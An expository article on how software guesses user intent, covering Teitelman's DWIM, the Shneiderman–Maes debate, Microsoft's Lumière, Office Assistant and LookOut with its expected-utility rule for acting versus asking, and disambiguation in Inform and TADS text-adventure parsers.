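# How software guesses what users want: lessons from games and interfaces for AI agents that follow instructions

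## What it means for software to guess what a user wants

Software that guesses what a user wants infers the goal behind an input, such as a typed command or a button press, and acts on that goal even when the input is wrong or incomplete. Spelling correctors, game controls and AI agents all do this in some form. A famous early example is DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", which Warren Teitelman wrote for Lisp programmers at the end of the 1960s.

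In *History of Interlisp*, Teitelman traced the idea for DWIM to two experiences. In 1960, a Fortran compiler reported that he had misspelled DIMENSION on line 70, and he could not see why a compiler that had identified the mistake didn't fix it and carry on. Years later, while using a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters, he realized that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood his typing without knowing what his program was for. He wanted the computer to do the same. He dated DWIM to 1970, but Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* gives 1968 and cites a 1969 publication by Teitelman, so the earlier date is probably right.

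### How DWIM worked

DWIM acted only when something went wrong, such as when the Lisp interpreter met a function or variable name with no definition. Instead of stopping with an error, the interpreter called DWIM's corrector, which compared the unknown word with a list of candidates suited to the context, such as the functions this user called often. *Automatic Error Correction*, a chapter of an early manual for Interlisp (the Lisp system that Teitelman helped to build), explains the scoring. The closeness score fell with each letter on which two words disagreed and rose with the length of the longer word, so PRTTYPRNT was closer to PRETTYPRINT than CS was to CONS, though each lacks two letters. Doubled letters and swapped pairs, both common slips by touch typists, did not count as disagreements.

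If one word was the closest match and close enough, DWIM substituted it, printed a line reporting the change and continued the computation. If two words tied, it offered no correction. For example, it did not correct CONZ, which is one letter away from both CONS and COND, two standard Lisp functions.

The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual describes a setting that controlled how much DWIM did without permission. In TRUSTING mode, it made most corrections without asking. In CAUTIOUS mode, the initial setting, it showed each proposed change to a stored program and waited for a yes or no. If the user typed nothing for some seconds, DWIM took the default answer, normally yes. Teitelman recalled users who started a computation, went for coffee and came back to find it finished, with several corrections made. In both modes, DWIM corrected misspellings in commands typed for immediate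 execution without asking. In the manual's example, a user defines a factorial function with five mistakes, runs it in TRUSTING mode, answers two questions and gets the right result.

*Automatic Error Correction* draws on experience with perhaps fifty users and judges that DWIM seldom missed an error the user thought it should have fixed and almost never made a wrong correction, but it gives no counts. It also claims that wrong corrections did no harm, because DWIM acted only after an error had occurred, when the user would have had to intervene anyway. After a bad guess, the user interrupted the computation, reversed the change with the UNDO command and made the repair by hand. A footnote allows one exception, a correction that set off something destructive before the user could stop it, but adds that this had not happened yet.

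A much-repeated story describes a DWIM ("Do What I Mean") feature guessing wrong. FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, takes it from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. In the story, Teitelman had added the feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the research centre he joined in 1972. A colleague typed `delete *$` to clear out old backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There were none, so the interpreter reported that it had found no match, treated the command as `delete *`, and began deleting every file on the disk. The colleague stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen files.

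There is little written evidence for the story. In an early version of *The Jargon File*, Steele, Finkel and colleagues described DWIM as able to guess, "sometimes even correctly". According to the 1983 text, "anything can happen" when DWIM fails. Neither version includes the story. The revision history in a later Jargon File shows no further updates until Eric Raymond revived the glossary in June 1990, so the story must have been added then or later. It has no date and does not name the victim, and Teitelman's own history omits it, so it is plausible lore at best. It does not necessarily contradict the manual, whose footnote was about corrections inside Lisp.

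True or not, the story contradicts both parts of the argument that a wrong guess does no harm. The command would have deleted nothing if left alone, so it needed no repair, and interrupting it did not restore the files already lost.

### Intent and instruction

`delete *$` was also a clear instruction, and the colleague meant it literally. An instruction is what the user typed, pressed or said, and the intent is what the user wants to happen. The two can differ even when the user makes no typing error. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example "Put the ball close to the box". Putting the ball inside the box might technically be closest, but hardly anyone who says this wants it there.

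An ambiguous instruction has two or more possible readings. "Move Wednesday's meeting forward two hours" means earlier to some people and later to others. An underspecified instruction leaves out something needed to carry it out as intended, such as the target or the limits. "Book us a table for dinner" has one reading but leaves out the restaurant, the time and the number of guests.

Ambiguous and underspecified instructions need different remedies. If an instruction is ambiguous, software can list the possible readings and let the user pick, provided it detects more than one. Users seldom warn it of the ambiguity, because a person with one reading in mind rarely notices the other. An underspecified instruction has no short list of readings to choose from, so the software has to fill in the missing detail from context, use a default, or ask. Nearly every instruction leaves something out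 (people who ask for a restaurant table to be booked don't say which telephone to use), so the label "underspecified" is only useful where the missing detail decides whether users get what they wanted.

Users could in principle spell out everything they want, but in practice they lack the patience and their inputs carry too little information. Pressing one of sixteen buttons conveys four bits, enough to distinguish sixteen possibilities. The goal behind the press might be to land on a particular ledge, just past some spikes, at the right moment, which is one of far more than sixteen possible outcomes. A short sentence carries more information than a button press but still far less than the plan in the speaker's head. Software has to infer the rest from what is on the screen, what the user did a minute ago, and what people in that position usually want.

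### The inference and its two errors

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how to combine the situation with the input:

P(goal | input) ∝ P(goal) × P(input | goal)

To find the probability of each candidate goal given the user's input, the software multiplies how likely that goal was beforehand (the prior) by how likely a user with that goal would be to produce this input (the likelihood). It then scales the products so that they add up to one.

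In the CONZ example, suppose with invented numbers that the user calls CONS three times as often as COND, and that a finger aiming for S hits Z by mistake twice as often as one aiming for D. Multiplying the two ratios makes CONS six times as likely as COND, which gives it a probability of six in seven, or about 86%. DWIM compared only the spellings and found a tie. It had rough stand-ins for both terms, but it never multiplied them. Its list of functions the user often called served as a prior, and its rule of not penalizing doubled letters reflected the mistakes typists make.

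The same rule suggests that a better corrector would have read `delete *$` as an attempt to delete backup files. Very few people at a shared research computer want to delete every file, and those few have no reason to add a dollar sign. Someone who wants to delete backups would type exactly this command. The absence of backup files hardly changes which goal is more likely.

The likelihood depends on a user model, meaning the software's assumptions about how a user's goals produce the user's behaviour. A programmer can write down those assumptions for typing slips, but DeepMind reports that most AI researchers think it hopeless to do so for phrases like "close to the box". Its own team learned from people instead. Hundreds of participants interacted with agents in a simulated playhouse for a combined total of more than 25 years, and people marked the moments when an agent made progress or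 a mistake. Agents trained on those judgements reached 92% of human performance in similar conditions, though mistakes in the playhouse did no harm.

Software that guesses can make two kinds of error: it can act when the user did not want it to, or fail to act when the user did. Reducing one tends to increase the other. DWIM's spelling corrector took a number that set how close a match had to be before it substituted a word, and a higher number meant fewer wrong corrections but more uncorrected typos. Asking first, as CAUTIOUS mode did, avoids some errors of both kinds but interrupts the user. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, a calculation that Microsoft researchers made explicit in the 1990s. DWIM could correct freely because users could reverse a wrong correction with UNDO in a few seconds.

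### Shneiderman against Maes

By 1997, designers were proposing that software take over whole tasks, and interface specialists disagreed publicly about whether it should. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) published excerpts from their debates at two conferences that year.

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982. With this approach, the user points at visible objects, each action is quick, incremental and reversible, and the display responds within a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder program showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart and let the user narrow them down with sliders. He wanted screens with 4,000 items or more. Pointing at one item among 4,000 conveys about twelve bits, three times as much as the button press described above, and leaves little doubt about which item the user means.

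His best argument was that people can answer for the result of an action when they can foresee what it will do. In cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he said, operators who are unsure how the automation will behave turn it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped. The press release for CHI 97 (1997), the second of the two conferences, added that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment, and that autonomous software gives them less of both.

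Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, argued for software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and interests, take the initiative and keep working while the user does something else. Her best argument was that people sometimes want to delegate a task, however good the interface for doing it themselves. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she would want someone else to fix it, and she did not mind losing control of the details so long as the job came out more or less right. One of her group's projects, Kasbah, let a user send an agent into a marketplace to haggle over the sale of a second-hand CD within limits the user set. The user could tell the agent to ask $12, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and hold out on price until near the end.

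A question from the audience about medical systems and cockpits showed how much of the disagreement depended on the harm an error could do. Maes replied that she had deliberately picked applications where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. Her case for guessing therefore did not extend to Shneiderman's control rooms, where mistakes are ruinous. Both also made concessions. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that users be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine does, if what the user saw stayed predictable.

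Maes and Shneiderman still disagreed about how far users can trust guesses that software makes out of their sight. An accident with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent, illustrates the problem. During the debate, a colleague took pictures with it without knowing that it focused on whatever was at the centre of the frame. It focused on the poster behind the speakers, and almost all the photographs were unusable. This is only an anecdote, and the published debate includes no experiment comparing the two approaches on the same task. Shneiderman closed with a plea for such studies.

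Language models have revived the debate. *Why Johnny Can’t Use Agents* (2025) connects it to the products now sold as AI agents. *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, by Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu, announced a workshop on combining the two approaches; Henry Lieberman had built one of the agents that Maes described in 1997. Maes is still optimistic about agents, but in MIT Media Lab's *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do* she calls the engineers who build them "extremely naive" about the human side. *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* proposes a mixture in which the user first makes a request in plain words, then refines it with a panel of buttons, sliders and menus that the software provides.

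### What an AI agent is

An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a language model that uses tools in a loop, for example to run commands or edit files. The model receives the user's instruction as text, usually a few sentences, often along with standing instructions that the user or a developer wrote earlier. It then produces text. When that text is a command, the surrounding program runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or the user interrupts. The text of any emails, web pages and files the agent opens is added to the same input as the user's instruction.

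DWIM came into play only when a word had no definition, but a language model interprets every instruction, including those that would have run without an error. A request such as "clean up the project folder" can lead to dozens of valid commands, and if one of them deletes something the user meant to keep, no error message will flag it.

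## Microsoft's Office Assistant and LookOut

The Office Assistant, the animated paperclip that Microsoft shipped with Office 97, is probably the best-known program that guessed what its users wanted. It grew out of Lumière, a research project whose prototype worked quite differently from the released product. Eric Horvitz, one of the Lumière researchers, later built LookOut, an email assistant. With it he worked out a rule for when software should act on a guess, ask the user, or leave the user alone.

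### Lumière

Horvitz and his colleagues at Microsoft Research started Lumière in 1993. They wanted software that could follow someone's work in Excel and infer what help, if any, the person needed. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how they first checked whether human experts could do this.

Microsoft researchers ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. People with varying experience of Excel worked through a set of tasks after being told that an experimental help system would track them and sometimes guess how to help. In another room, Excel experts who did not know the tasks watched a copy of the screen and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor.

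The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice did real harm because users took it seriously, even though the researchers had called the system experimental, and often left their task to try the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more advice along the same lines. With practice they grew more cautious. They gave less advice, broke it into small steps and began it with "if you are trying to".

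The study also gave the researchers a list of clues. Users who search through several menus, or click on parts of the screen that do nothing, probably can't find a command. A sudden pause after a busy spell may mean that the user is stuck. Users who undo an action, or open a dialog box and close it straight away, did not get what they wanted. Dwelling on one chart or passage and doing something the long way round were also clues. The document's content could be informative too, but the first prototypes made little use of it.

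A single clue is weak evidence, since a user might pause only because the phone rang. The researchers therefore combined the clues in a Bayesian network, which links variables so that the probability of each depends on those that influence it. In one part of their network, users who would welcome help are more likely to pause and to have searched through menus. Their expertise and the difficulty of the task affect how likely they are to want help, and distraction is a separate cause of pauses.

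Some invented numbers show how the clues add up. Suppose a user wants help 10% of the time, pauses three times as often when wanting help as when not, and searches through menus five times as often. The odds that the user wants help start at 1 to 9. A pause raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A menu search on top of the pause raises them to 15 to 9, or about 63%. (The multiplication assumes that pauses and menu searches are otherwise unrelated.)

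Clues also lose relevance over time. A menu search from ten minutes ago has little bearing on what the user wants now, so experts estimated how long each clue stayed relevant, in some cases as a half-life counted in user actions. To collect the clues, the researchers needed a special version of Excel that reported what users were doing. They also wrote a small language for turning streams of clicks into patterns such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering".

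The finished prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem in Excel. It continually updated two estimates, which problem the user probably had and how likely the user was to want help at that moment. If the user typed a question, the prototype combined evidence from the words with evidence from the user's actions. It also kept a lasting record of completed tasks and help topics read, as a measure of the user's skill.

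A small window with suggestions appeared when the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold. In one demonstration, it appeared after the user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that users could set the threshold themselves with a slider in the window, which ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more". If they ignored the window and kept typing, it showed a brief apology and vanished. It did not come back until the list of likely topics had changed.

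Horvitz, Breese and colleagues give no figures for how often the network guessed right. Their experiment showed that human experts could make such guesses with difficulty, but it did not measure how well the software made them.

### What Microsoft shipped

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, explains in his memoir *Hardcore Software* why the product team was interested. Most workplaces had one person who had mastered Office, and everyone else asked that person for help. Customers often wrote in to request features that Office already had. The team wanted Office itself to give the kind of help that the local expert gave.

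The Office Assistant kept the idea of inferring users' needs from their recent actions and the words of their questions. Sinofsky gives an example of each in an earlier blog post, Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*. If a user clicked Print, cancelled, clicked Print again and then clicked on the character, the Assistant suggested help with printing. A user who asked how to send Christmas cards to all their contacts got directions to the mail merge feature without having to know its name.

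The Office Assistant left out much of the rest of Lumière. It covered as many as thousands of user goals in each Office application, but in far less depth than Lumière's 40 problems. Horvitz and colleagues report that it kept no lasting record of the user, did not estimate the user's skill, and considered only a few simple, recent actions without combining them into patterns. They add that when the user typed a question, it ignored what the user had just been doing. A few months after the release, Horvitz played down the Assistant's intelligence to Salon (1997), which described it as guessing from probabilities attached to keywords.

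Most importantly, the Assistant left out the estimate of whether the user wanted help at that moment. Its Bayesian part worked only when the user called on it. The Office team added a fairly simple set of rules to make the character appear unasked. Horvitz recalls that his group heard about this plan and worried that the tips would distract people.

### Why users disliked it

One of those rules became notorious, and Sinofsky calls it "the mistake". If a user started a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the character said that the user seemed to be writing a letter. Users who accepted its help got a very complicated series of options, most of which they never used. The team had thought the prompt was acceptable because Word already advertised the same feature in a yellow bar at the top of the screen.

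The Assistant was almost certainly right that someone who types "Dear Anna" at the top of a blank page is writing a letter, but that person may not want help. Lumière estimated the user's task and their need for help separately, whereas under the letter rule the Assistant offered help to anyone who seemed to be writing a letter. A student quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* said he had learned to write letters in second grade. The Assistant had no record of users' skills, so it could not tell him from a beginner.

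The Crimson was reporting on *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, a Stanford thesis by Luke Swartz, who interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with several on-screen helpers. Swartz thought the letter prompt was the Assistant's main fault, and concluded that helpers should let users feel in control and follow ordinary etiquette. He found that some users thought the paperclip was helpful and even entertaining. He also reports that people's reactions depended on a helper's label and whether it looked like a character.

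Virginia Postrel had already argued in *Feature Creature* (Forbes ASAP, 1998) that Word drove people crazy by presuming to know what they wanted, not by its cute graphics. In her example, a user types "A." and Word turns the document into an outline without even offering help first.

These accounts don't show whether people object to all unrequested help or only to bad help. Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, in *Be Quiet?*, tested this by making the help good. They asked 49 students to make 25 changes to a document in an unfamiliar text editor with no menus and no mouse. One group had a printed manual. Another could ask questions of a talking face on the screen, controlled by a hidden experimenter. For a third group, the face also volunteered advice when a student did something inefficiently or when the next step was obvious. It suggested each command at most once, and never one that the student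 had already used or asked about.

Both groups with the talking face rated its help as valuable, although the researchers had suspected that unrequested advice would annoy people. The advice did not make anyone faster, and the average times were 874 seconds with volunteered advice, 869 with answers only and 805 with the manual, differences small enough to be chance. The experiment suggests that people will tolerate interruptions from a competent helper, at least for a quarter of an hour while they learn something new, but Word users who had written hundreds of letters were in a different position. *Need Help?* reports a later randomized experiment in which a language model replaced the hidden experimenter, and programmers benefited significantly from its unrequested suggestions.

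Some people may also dislike being watched. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Rickenberg and Reeves in which people made more mistakes and felt more anxious when an on-screen character monitored them than when it ignored them. Some of the irritation was unrelated to guessing, because the paperclip also delivered Office's routine messages, such as the question about saving a file.

Sinofsky and Horvitz disagree about what went wrong with the Assistant. Sinofsky writes that the Bayesian approach "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible next steps. He was hurt when the researcher who had contributed the technology told a magazine that the product had not used enough of it. The letter prompt supports the researcher's view, because it came from a fixed rule and so its failure is not evidence against Lumière's method. But Microsoft never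 shipped that method for deciding when to interrupt, so no one knows whether customers would have liked it better. Praise in the laboratory would not have settled the question, since the Assistant itself went through more usability testing than any earlier Office feature and Sinofsky remembers frequent praise.

Microsoft (2001) announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, four years after its debut.

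### LookOut, step by step

LookOut, which ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, dealt with a much narrower problem than the Office Assistant. It tried to guess whether someone reading an email wanted to open the calendar or schedule an appointment. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz presented LookOut as a way to combine direct manipulation with software agents. He called this combination mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the user or the software can take the next step toward the user's goal.

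When the user opened a message, LookOut passed its text to a linear support vector machine, a classifier that learns from examples how strongly each feature of a text counts for or against a category. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. For each new message, the classifier estimated the probability p that the user would want the calendar, and LookOut compared p with two thresholds. It did nothing if p was below the lower threshold, asked the user if p was between the two, and acted without asking if p was above the upper one.

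If LookOut went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time. It interpreted dates relative to the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email meant today, and it could interpret phrases such as "grab lunch". It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If it could not determine a day and time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month and let the user pick the slot. Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in the calendar.

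LookOut could ask its questions through ordinary dialog boxes or through an animated character that spoke and listened. Horvitz evidently did not think the paperclip's problem was that it was a character. Users could answer "sure" or "go away", or close the message. If they declined, the character nodded and disappeared. If they did not answer, it waited, made an apologetic gesture and left. It waited longer when p was higher or when it heard the user say something like "hmmm".

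LookOut also missed cases in which the user did want the calendar. The user could then start the service by clicking an icon in the corner of the screen. In manual mode, LookOut acted only when asked, but it could put a red check mark on the icon when it would otherwise have acted on its own. Users could hover over the icon to see what LookOut would have done, which let them judge its guesses before trusting it to act on them.

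LookOut also had to time its offers well, because an offer that arrives while the user is still reading is distracting, and one that arrives late saves little work. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. The delays fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, rising slowly with length for short messages, then steeply, then levelling off. In the sample he plotted from one user, the delays fall within about ten seconds. LookOut used a default timing model based on these studies, but it could also fit a model to an individual user or wait for a fixed time that the user had chosen.

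### When to act and when to ask

Horvitz derived LookOut's thresholds from expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, and an expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Write G for the case in which the user has the goal and A for acting, with ¬ meaning "not". Then u(A,¬G), for example, is the utility of acting when the user does not have the goal. If the user has the goal with probability p, the expected utilities are:

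acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

not acting: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The threshold probability p* is the value of p at which the two are equal. Setting them equal and collecting terms gives:

p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is the benefit of acting when the user wants it. The bracket on the right is the cost of acting when the user does not. Solving for p* gives:

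p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / {[u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)]}

The threshold is therefore the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. If the harm equals the benefit, the software should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the software should act only above 90%.

The threshold depends on the situation. It rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted calendar window does more harm then. It is lower on a large screen, where the window does less harm if it covers nothing important, and when the user is in a hurry and loses more if the software fails to help.

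Asking, written D for dialog, adds a third expected utility:

asking: p × u(D,G) + (1 − p) × u(D,¬G)

If the user wants the action, a question is usually a little worse than just getting it. If the user doesn't, a question is usually much better than an unwanted action. Here is an example with invented utilities:

| | User has the goal (G) | User does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Act (A) | 1 | 0 |
| Do not act (¬A) | 0.2 | 1 |
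| Ask (D) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, acting is worth p, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p, and asking is worth 0.8 + 0.1p. If the software can't ask, it should act when p is above 0.56. If it can ask, it should do nothing when p is below 0.22, ask when p is between 0.22 and 0.89, and act when p is higher. At p = 0.5, for example, asking is worth 0.85, doing nothing 0.6, and acting 0.5.

Now suppose a wrong action is disastrous, with u(A,¬G) = −4. (Horvitz keeps his utilities between zero and one, but rescaling or shifting them all together does not change the thresholds.) The expected utility of acting is now 5p − 4, which is higher than that of asking only when p is above 0.98, so the software should ask across nearly the whole range of p.

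Suppose instead that the user can undo a wrong action with less effort than it takes to answer a question, so that u(A,¬G) = 0.85. Acting is then worth 0.85 + 0.15p, which is more than asking at every value of p, so the software should never ask. It should act whenever p exceeds 0.16. DWIM's spelling corrections were roughly like this.

Asking is the best choice only if questions don't annoy the user too much. If both utilities for asking in the first set are lowered by 0.3 to reflect more annoying questions, the range in which asking is best disappears, and the software again switches between doing nothing and acting at 0.56. Lumière's researchers had also tried to estimate the value of information, the expected improvement in the result from learning something before deciding, to find out which questions were worth asking.

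### Where the numbers come from

The derivation is sound, but its results are only as good as the utilities and probability it uses, which are not easy to get.

Users could change LookOut's default utilities or set its two thresholds directly, as Lumière's users did with their slider. Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad different outcomes are. For example, the upper threshold is how likely it must be that the user wants an action before LookOut acts without asking. Someone who sets it at 90% is implicitly judging that the extra harm of an unwanted action over an unwanted question is nine times the bother of being asked about an action they did want.

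One set of utilities was good enough for LookOut because it provided one service, and its worst mistake was an unwanted window or a wrong draft appointment. A program that can delete files as well as open calendars needs different utilities for each action, and sometimes for each file. It also has to consider several possible goals, while the formula covers only whether the user has one particular goal. The Office Assistant had thousands of possible goals to consider.

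LookOut's probabilities can also be wrong. Its first training set contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages. Unless the designers adjusted for this, the probabilities would be right only for a user who wanted the calendar for half of all email. For someone who wants it for one message in ten, the odds should be nine times lower, so a reported 90% should be 50%. With the first set of utilities above, LookOut would act on that message when it should ask.

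More data from the user's own mail would help, and LookOut kept learning. It recorded a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading it. But this could reproduce the problem that misled the experts in the Lumière study. If a mistaken offer of help led the user to open the calendar, LookOut would record the bad guess as a good one.

High thresholds are also hard to check. Of 100 messages scored at 98%, about two should be wrong, but finding one or four wrong wouldn't prove much about whether the score is accurate. Actions that can do more harm need more accurate probabilities, and that accuracy is harder to confirm.

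### Twelve principles and eighteen guidelines

Horvitz's paper opens with twelve design principles, several of which help even when the numbers in the formula are wrong. Four limit the harm from wrong guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the service directly, a poor guess should disrupt them little, the software should do less when it is less sure, and users should be able to finish or correct its work. The week view, for example, is useful whichever day the meeting is on. These principles raise u(A,¬G), which makes it safer to act on an uncertain guess.

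Five others concern the decision to step in. The service should offer more than users could easily do by hand. The software should take account of its uncertainty about their goals, weigh the costs and benefits of acting, choose a moment that suits their attention, and ask a question when the answer would settle something important. The last three concern working with the same person over time. The software should be polite, remember recent exchanges so that the user can refer back to them, and keep learning.

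Word's letter prompt broke several of these principles. It offered something most users could do by hand, interrupted them just as they began to write, and led to more work if they accepted. The principles are one designer's advice, drawn from building systems. Horvitz reports no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, and no figures for how often it guessed right. Eight years later, his *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* still described the field as in its infancy.

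In 2019, Amershi and colleagues drew up 18 guidelines for products that use AI, based on earlier advice from many fields. They grouped the guidelines by whether they apply at first contact, during use, when the system is wrong, or over time. Some restate Horvitz's advice that software should time its services to the context, respect social norms, remember recent interactions and learn from the user's behaviour. Others add that the product should make clear what it can do and how well it can do it, work against social biases, and adapt cautiously. It should also show users how their actions will affect its later behaviour, and tell them when its abilities change. Many of these additions are meant to help users understand the software, whereas Horvitz had concentrated on what it should infer about them.

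In *Player-AI Interaction* (2021), Zhu, Villareale and colleagues applied these guidelines to games. They collected 38 games in which the player interacts with a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples or from trial and error. In *Creatures*, for instance, the player pets or slaps an animal to teach it to behave. Two researchers played the 31 games that were available and judged whether each one clearly applied, partly applied or violated each guideline.

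The games gave good feedback during play. None of the 31 failed to show relevant information, and 26 changed the network's behaviour without disrupting the game. But they explained the network poorly. Of the 31, 27 gave no advance information about how well it worked, 22 did not show how the player's actions would affect it, and 28 gave no notice when its abilities changed.

This was often deliberate. The developers of *Semantris*, a word game, invite players to find out which references the AI understands, so listing its limits would spoil the game. Games in which the network is an opponent scored lowest, at 35%, compared with 60% for games in which the player trains it. Beating an opponent would be no fun if the game revealed its weaknesses. The scores measure how closely a game follows the guidelines, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether players were better off in the games that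 scored well. Unlike someone playing a game, a person who wants to add an appointment to a calendar does not want to discover the software's limits by trial and error.

The researchers left out all the guidelines for when the system is wrong, arguing that players expect to fail and that failing is part of the fun. In *How to Train Your Snake*, for example, the first snake dies immediately, which gives the player something to fix. But the omitted guidelines are the ones that matter most when software guesses what someone wants, and games have to make such guesses too. A player who types a sensible command and gets an error message has failed at something that was never meant to be part of the game.

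## Text adventure games: reading typed commands

A text adventure describes a scene in words, and the player types what to do next, such as TAKE LAMP or GO NORTH. A part of the program called the parser turns the typed words into an action. The best-known early text adventure is *Zork*, which Tim Anderson, Marc Blank, Bruce Daniels and Dave Lebling wrote on a PDP-10 computer. 50 Years of Text Games' *1977 zork* dates its first appearance to June 1977 and its commercial release to December 1980. Infocom, which some of *Zork*'s creators helped found, used descendants of the *Zork* parser in its games through the 1980s.

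Many later authors have used Inform, a free authoring system by Graham Nelson that comes with a parser. Inform's manuals include the parser's rules, so readers can trace a guess from the typed words to the action.

### From words to an action

The parser starts with the verb. Each verb has one or more patterns for what may follow it, and the parser tries them in turn. For example, PUT takes an object, then IN, then another object. Where a pattern requires an object, the parser considers only those the command can refer to, normally the ones the player's character can see. It keeps those that match the most typed words. A game may contain hundreds of objects, but these steps usually leave one or two.

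If several objects match equally well, the parser scores them, unless only one suits the verb, in which case it picks that one. Inform's *Helping the parser out of trouble* lists the points used in Inform 6. An object gets 500 points if it suits the verb, for example if the verb needs a held object and the player is holding it. It gets 100 points for not being hidden, up to 60 for where it is, 10 for not being scenery, 5 for not being the player's own body, and 1 for agreeing with a pronoun the player typed. The game's author can add up to 9,000 more in steps of 1,000, and even one step outweighs all the other points, which total at most 676.

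Here is a slightly expanded version of the manual's own example. A player types EAT BLACK in a room with a Black Forest gateau and a black rod on the floor and a black curtain that is part of the scenery. The author has given 3,000 points to edible things when the verb is EAT, 2,000 to anything else that is not scenery, and 1,000 to scenery. The three objects get the same points for everything else, so only two columns matter:

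| | Author's points | Not scenery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest gateau | 3,000 | 10 | 3,010 |
| Black rod | 2,000 | 10 | 2,010 |
| Black curtain | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The parser picks the gateau.

Suppose the player types GET COIN in a room with a bronze coin and four gold coins, all with the same score. The parser groups together any objects that no further typing could tell apart, so the four gold coins form one group. The tie is between two groups, so the parser asks, "Which do you mean, the bronze coin or a gold coin?" If the player types GOLD, the parser inserts the word into the original command and starts again with GET GOLD COIN. The four gold coins still tie, but they are all in one group, so the parser picks one without asking again, because the answer would make no difference. A player who would rather not answer a question can type a new command instead.

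The parser also asks the player only when the top scores are exactly tied. Otherwise it picks the highest-scoring option, whether the lead is one point or 1,000. LookOut, by contrast, asked whenever its confidence was too low to act.

Inform's standard points depend mostly on where an object is. TADS, a rival authoring system, also lets authors account for its state. In an example from TADS's *Verify*, a player types OPEN RED near a red door, a red box and a red cup. Nobody can open a cup, so if the door is closed and the box is intact, the parser asks whether the player means the door or the box. If the door is already open, it picks the box. If the door is open and the box is broken, it picks the door and reports that it is already open. No reading of the command would work in that last case, but the parser still picks the least absurd one, so the error message is about the object the player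 probably meant.

### "Does the player mean"

Inform 7, released in 2006, lets authors write rules in something close to English. The manual's *Does the player mean* gives the example of a player in Paris who types GET TOWER beside the Eiffel Tower and a souvenir model of it. By default, the parser asks which one the player means, which the manual calls "a silly question". The author can prevent this with one line: "Does the player mean taking the great Eiffel Tower: it is very unlikely." The game then picks up the souvenir and prints its choice in brackets.

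Authors can rate a reading as very likely, likely, possible, unlikely or very unlikely, and a reading with no rating counts as possible. A rating can depend on the situation. In another of the manual's examples, players are very unlikely to mean the cursed dagger of Thog, but likely to mean it if they are hypnotized. The rules apply only to ambiguous commands, so GET GREAT EIFFEL TOWER always refers to the real one.

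The ratings don't always help, because the parser usually interprets the first noun before the second. In THROW POLISH AT TREE, a rule that players are likely to throw the can of shoe polish at the tree may not help the parser interpret POLISH, because it hasn't identified the tree yet.

The ratings are a rough version of the prior in Bayes' rule, but they only rank readings and can't record how harmful an action would be. An author who wants to keep players from picking up a cursed dagger by accident has to rate that action as unlikely, even if players often mean it. In TADS, authors can rate how suitable an object is as a target (100 is the default, 150 is particularly suitable) and separately mark an action as dangerous. The game then performs that action only if the player clearly names the object.

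Inform 7 also applies the same ratings to ambiguous commands and underspecified ones. Jon Ingold describes the resulting problem in *Disambiguation Control*, an Inform 7 add-on. Suppose a game has a tree with a tree house in it. A player who types TREE could mean either, and when the game asks which, the only sensible answer is TREE, so it asks again. The usual fix is to rate the tree as likely. But then, if a player types only TAKE, the game may fill in "(the tree)" and reply that it is fixed in place.

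If the player types TAKE with no object, Ingold's add-on fills one in only if there is a single sensible candidate. If there are several, it lists them, up to a default limit of six. If there are more, it asks what the player wants to take without listing them. Ingold also warns authors against using too many rating levels, because finer ratings produce fewer ties and so more guesses that the player does not understand.

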